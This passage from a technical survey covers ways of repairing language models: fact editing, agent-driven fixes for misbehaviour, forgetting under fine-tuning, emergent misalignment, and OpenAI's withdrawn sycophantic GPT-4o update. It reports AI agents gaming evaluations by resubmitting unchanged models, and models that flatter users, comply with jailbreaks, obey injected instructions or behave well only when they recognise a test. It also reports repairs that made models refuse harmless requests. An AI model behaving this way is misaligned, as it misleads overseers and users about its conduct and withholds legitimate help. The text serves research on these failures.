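A language model failure such as flattering users can appear in countless conversations, each with many acceptable answers, so a repair set can only sample it. Nobody can replay the original training data in full, because it is enormous and most companies don't release it. Proving that a repair works is also infeasible, because most of the models in this section have between one billion and 72 billion weights, far more than the networks in the verification competition.

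### Correcting single facts

Correcting a fact is the most similar to the repairs in earlier sections, because a factual question has one right answer. In 2020, Zhu and colleagues limited how much fine-tuning could change the weights, which reduced the damage to other facts but didn't prevent it. Many researchers turned instead to direct editing, which calculates the weight change with a formula.

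The best-known editing methods treat one matrix W inside the model as a lookup device. A phrase such as "The capital of France is" produces an internal vector k, and later layers read the answer from Wk. To change the fact, the method finds a vector v that would lead to the new answer. It then makes W turn k into v while disturbing the outputs for a sample of other vectors h as little as possible. For a single fact, the solution is

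W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

where C is the sum of hhᵀ over the sample. A gradient step on this layer would have k in place of C⁻¹k. Multiplying by C⁻¹ shrinks the change in directions that the other vectors use heavily. MEMIT extends this idea to many facts at once, and AlphaEdit also removes any part of the change that would affect a stored sample of old knowledge.

Fine-tuning did badly in comparisons with these methods. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) found a reason in the published code. Researchers had trained the model on each fact until the model learned it, then moved on to the next without returning to earlier ones. Ordinary fine-tuning passes over the whole set several times. Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on 1,000 facts both ways. After one-at-a-time training, the model's accuracy was 51% on the first 200 facts and 96%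 on the last 200. After ordinary training, it was at least 97% on every group of 200. Larger batches also reduced the damage to the model's general abilities.

They then fine-tuned 160 different parts of the model separately. Almost any part could learn the facts, but the parts differed more in their side effects. The resulting method, LocFT-BF, tunes one well-chosen matrix or layer. The table shows results after 3,000 edits from ZsRE, a set of factual questions. All figures are percentages, and "benchmarks" is the average score on five general tests. RLEdit trains a second network to predict the weight changes, and Yang and colleagues classify UltraEdit as the same type of method.

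| Method | Llama-3-8B: edited facts | Paraphrases | Benchmarks | Mistral-7B: edited facts | Paraphrases | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | – | – | 57.3 | – | – | 44.8 |
| MEMIT | 26.2 | 23.3 | 25.7 | 24.3 | 19.6 | 18.1 |
| AlphaEdit | 64.5 | 40.6 | 54.7 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 15.1 |
| RLEdit | 66.7 | 59.4 | 57.4 | 26.1 | 19.5 | 21.3 |
| UltraEdit | 34.9 | 22.7 | 55.9 | 40.4 | 23.4 | 44.2 |
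| LocFT-BF | 99.0 | 75.8 | 57.0 | 98.9 | 49.6 | 42.7 |

Fine-tuning also worked at a much larger scale. After 100,000 edits, Qwen2.5-72B got 99.8% of the edited facts and 57.6% of the paraphrases right, and its benchmark average fell from 64.8% to 62.5%. Fine-tuning's weakest result was on CounterFact, another set of edits whose paraphrase test puts irrelevant text before the question. Qwen2.5-7B passed only 11.8% of these tests after fine-tuning, compared with 40.9% after MEMIT. Yang and colleagues report that fine-tuning outperforms MEMIT on this test when such text is added to the training examples.

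LocFT-BF trains on all the facts together, while sequential editing takes them as they arrive, so the comparison isn't quite like for like. For a stream of new facts, Yang and colleagues suggest fine-tuning again on the whole collection, which amounts to replaying every past repair. At 0.27 seconds per fact, a run over 3,000 facts takes about 14 minutes. Yang and colleagues also chose which part of each model to tune by testing on ZsRE and three of the five benchmarks, which favours their method in the table.

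General benchmarks can miss damage to unrelated facts. CounterFact tests for it with questions about similar subjects, whose answers shouldn't change. *Rethinking Residual Distribution in Locate-then-Edit Model Editing* (2025) reprints results in which the score on this test fell from 89.5% to 51.6% after 2,000 MEMIT edits in batches of 100. Yang and colleagues' main comparison has no such test, so its high success rates don't show that fine-tuning leaves facts about similar subjects unchanged.

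Editing methods have also improved by taking earlier edits into account. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) reports that methods that don't do this typically degrade after a few hundred edits, while those that do last for thousands. Its own version of MEMIT, which aims to match the result of making all the edits at once, still scored well after tens of thousands of edits, including on unrelated inputs. Fine-tuning is clearly one of the leading methods, but its advantage over the 2025 versions of its rivals may not hold against newer ones.

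### Correcting a kind of behaviour

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tried to repair ten kinds of misbehaviour. These included sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief), deception, and compliance with jailbreaks (harmful requests disguised to get past a model's refusals). For each failure, they chose an open model with 2 to 7 billion weights and plenty of room to improve. AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 then proposed a repair, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, received its scores and tried again, for up to 48 hours. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, had already used an agent in a similar way against sycophancy, political bias and jailbreaks.

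The agents proposed 1,601 methods. Just over half trained the model on example answers, and 28% used preference optimization on pairs of better and worse answers. Most (63%) also protected the model's existing abilities, either by penalizing changes in its outputs or by replaying a sample of ordinary instructions. Three quarters took some of their training answers from the model being repaired, since the rules forbade copying a stronger one. One method used pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a stated claim was true, so the model couldn't succeed just by disagreeing more often.

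Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. For each one, the researchers calculated the share of the gap to a perfect score that the repair closed:

(score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

A rise from 0.5 to 0.8 closes 60% of the gap to 1.0. A repair's overall score is the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. Anthropic says the best repairs closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. All ten of these repairs also improved a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The scores are somewhat optimistic because each winning repair was the best of roughly 150 noisy results.

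To check for side effects, the researchers tested each repaired model on 300 general knowledge questions (MMLU), 200 school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and 200 prompts with precise instructions (IFEval). They rejected a repair only if the repaired model's 95% confidence interval on one of these tests lay entirely below the original model's. With so few questions, a repaired model could lose about 11 to 13 points and still pass.

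The paper's appendix reports lower benchmark scores after the repairs, although Anthropic's summary says that the repairs didn't degrade capabilities. IFEval scores fell for all ten winning repairs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases, and the repair for reward hacking lost 10 points on GSM8K. No single drop was large enough to fail the check. But if rises and falls were equally likely and the ten tests were independent, all ten scores would fall only about once in a thousand times. The tests aren't fully independent, because they used the same prompts and some of the same models, but the pattern still suggests a real loss.

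A repair aimed at only one benchmark generalized badly. One team of agents worked on prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the text it is processing. Their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on the benchmark it was optimized for but only 2.0% on a second, and it made the model worse on a third. A small repair set causes the same overfitting in an image classifier, except that here the model learned the style of a whole benchmark.

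A model can also look safer by refusing more requests. When agents worked on ten failures at once in GLM-4-32B, a larger open model, their best acceptable repair scored 21.6 on a combined measure of safety. Another repair scored 48.0, but the researchers rejected it because it made the model refuse harmless requests more often. Of the 73 repairs they rejected in this run, 69 had this fault.

Plain fine-tuning on example answers did little to reduce sycophancy. When the agents could use only this method, their best result closed 6% of the gap. This rose to 18.7% when they could also use distillation from a frozen copy of the model, and to 26.4% when they could use any method. Each figure comes from one run on one small model, so the size of the differences is uncertain.

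The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 5 build training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. Training on about 2,400 examples closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. The score came from the same automated audit that had guided the search, so it probably favours the new data.

### Reinforcement learning and forgetting

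Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on answers someone else chose. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Several 2025 studies found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained models on one task and measured how much accuracy they lost on others. The answers used for supervised fine-tuning came from a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B. The table gives changes in percentage points, and a negative loss means that accuracy rose.

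| Model and new task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss elsewhere | Reinforcement: gain | Reinforcement: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, number puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
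| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, number puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

The researchers trace the difference to the model's use of its own current answers. Removing the penalty on drift from the original model had little effect in most cases. Supervised training on correct answers that the original model had written still caused a lot of forgetting. But when the model wrote new answers before each pass through the data, supervised training caused little or no forgetting. Generating answers only once per pass makes this method a practical option for repairs.

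Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, offer an explanation based on KL divergence, the measure of change in outputs that distillation uses. Suppose a model gives the two acceptable answers to a question probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1, and gives wrong answers the remaining 0.3. Reinforcement learning only needs to shift probability away from the wrong answers. If it lowers their share to 0.01 and keeps the ratio between the two acceptable answers, the divergence from the old model is 0.78. Supervised training on the rarer answer might raise its probability to 0.98 and lower the other's to 0.01. The model would be right just as often, but the divergence would be 3.25.

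The divergence on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small experiment with images of digits and clothes, and 71% in language models. When Shenfeld and colleagues chose the supervised labels in the small experiment to minimize the divergence, supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

This explanation is still disputed. Chen, Razin and colleagues found that the relationship didn't always hold in their experiments, and *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) describes a case in which reinforcement learning preserved old skills better despite a larger divergence. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) suggests another possible cause. In its simple linear model, even correct examples cause forgetting if training also teaches the model their style. The source of the examples also matters. In *How RL Reshapes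 LLM Reasoning* (2026), answers from a Qwen model caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in another Qwen model.

Poor tuning may explain part of supervised fine-tuning's bad record. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) notes that some studies used a fixed training recipe or chose the learning rate only by performance on the new task. Prashant and colleagues' results, described earlier, also show how much a smaller learning rate can help. But poor tuning can't be the whole explanation, because Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs for each method.

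Reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers that the model produces. If a model gives the correct new fact once in a million attempts, that answer would almost never come up during training. Supervised fine-tuning is therefore a better way to teach such facts, and reinforcement learning suits behaviour that the model already shows some of the time.

### Broad effects of narrow training

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can change how a model behaves far outside that task. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write code with security flaws, and the models then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It matters for repair because a model may learn more from a repair set than its author intended.

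Later studies disagree about how common the effect is. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes it as robust across model families, sizes and training methods, including rank-one updates. But *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that Schreiber and Goldstein found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, mostly among the largest. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the effect but found it sensitive to seemingly minor features of the training data.

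*An Emergent Mirage* also shows that a quick repair can be misleading. A few good examples seemed to remove the misalignment almost at once, but this was mostly because they differed in length from the bad ones. Once the researchers had evened out the lengths, they could make the model misaligned, repair it and make it misaligned again.

The cause is still unclear. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* argues that narrow training draws on a kind of character already present in the model. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found evidence that fits this idea. They could use a model's internal activity on particular questions before fine-tuning to predict how well aligned its answers to those questions would be afterward. They also found that fine-tuning shifted this activity in similar directions for training prompts and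 unrelated test prompts. This resembles the interference between inputs described earlier, on a much larger scale.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

A company can also change a model's behaviour broadly without meaning to. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

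The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including a new reinforcement learning reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers. Reinforcement learning may preserve old abilities well, but it can still spread bad behaviour if the reward favours it.

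Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, and a small group of users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and chose to trust the positive results. The rollout finished on a Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI could see the problem and changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

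OpenAI has since said that it will add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing and let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics are good. It was able to recover quickly because it still had the old model, so a developer should keep the old weights after any repair.

### Re-evaluation in place of proof

Nobody can prove that a repaired language model has kept its good behaviour, so developers have to test it again. The most informative test is to run the original and repaired models on the full evaluation suite, including tests unrelated to the repair, and compare their answers one by one.

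This comparison can reveal damage that doesn't show in overall scores. Suppose a model follows 120 of 200 test instructions (60%) before a repair and 100 (50%) afterwards. Each score has a margin of error of about 7 points, so the intervals overlap and the repair would pass the check that Chen, Wen and Kirchner used. Comparing the answers one by one might show that the repair broke 24 and fixed 4, a negative flip rate of 12%. If each changed answer were equally likely to be broken or fixed, a split this uneven would happen less than once in 5,000 times.

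Some flips are due to chance, because most language models generate text partly at random. Running the original model twice shows how many answers change without any repair. For multiple-choice questions, the correction by Harmon and colleagues estimates the effect of lucky guesses. Open-ended answers also need a judge, usually another language model, whose mistakes add flips.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* recommends testing a repaired model for bad behaviour by measuring its change from the original model, because the repaired model's score alone doesn't show which problems are new. It also compares each harmful fine-tuning dataset with a matching harmless one, which helps show whether the harmful content caused the change or any fine-tuning would have.

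Even a large test suite can miss rare failures. If a model behaves well in all of 1,000 random test conversations, we can say with 95% confidence only that it fails in fewer than about 0.3% of such conversations. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If each of them had one such conversation a week, a failure rate of 0.3% would mean 1.5 million failures a week.

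Other failures appear only in particular circumstances. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites a 2026 study of three methods that companies use to reduce misalignment. The methods reduced it, but some of the remaining misalignment appeared only when a prompt contained certain cues, some of them harmless. A test suite without these cues would make the repair look more complete than it was. A model might also behave well only because it recognizes a test, so in their larger experiments Chen, Wen and Kirchner rejected repairs that made models more likely to recognize tests.

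Repeated testing creates another problem, because a developer who tries enough repairs will eventually find one that passes by luck. Chen, Wen and Kirchner caught their agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a better score. Developers can guard against this with a final set of tests that they did not use to choose the repair, but this does not protect against mistakes in the tests themselves. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that when AI agents do the research, their work could contain systematic errors that neither they nor human reviewers notice, leaving developers confident in a model that is still unsafe.
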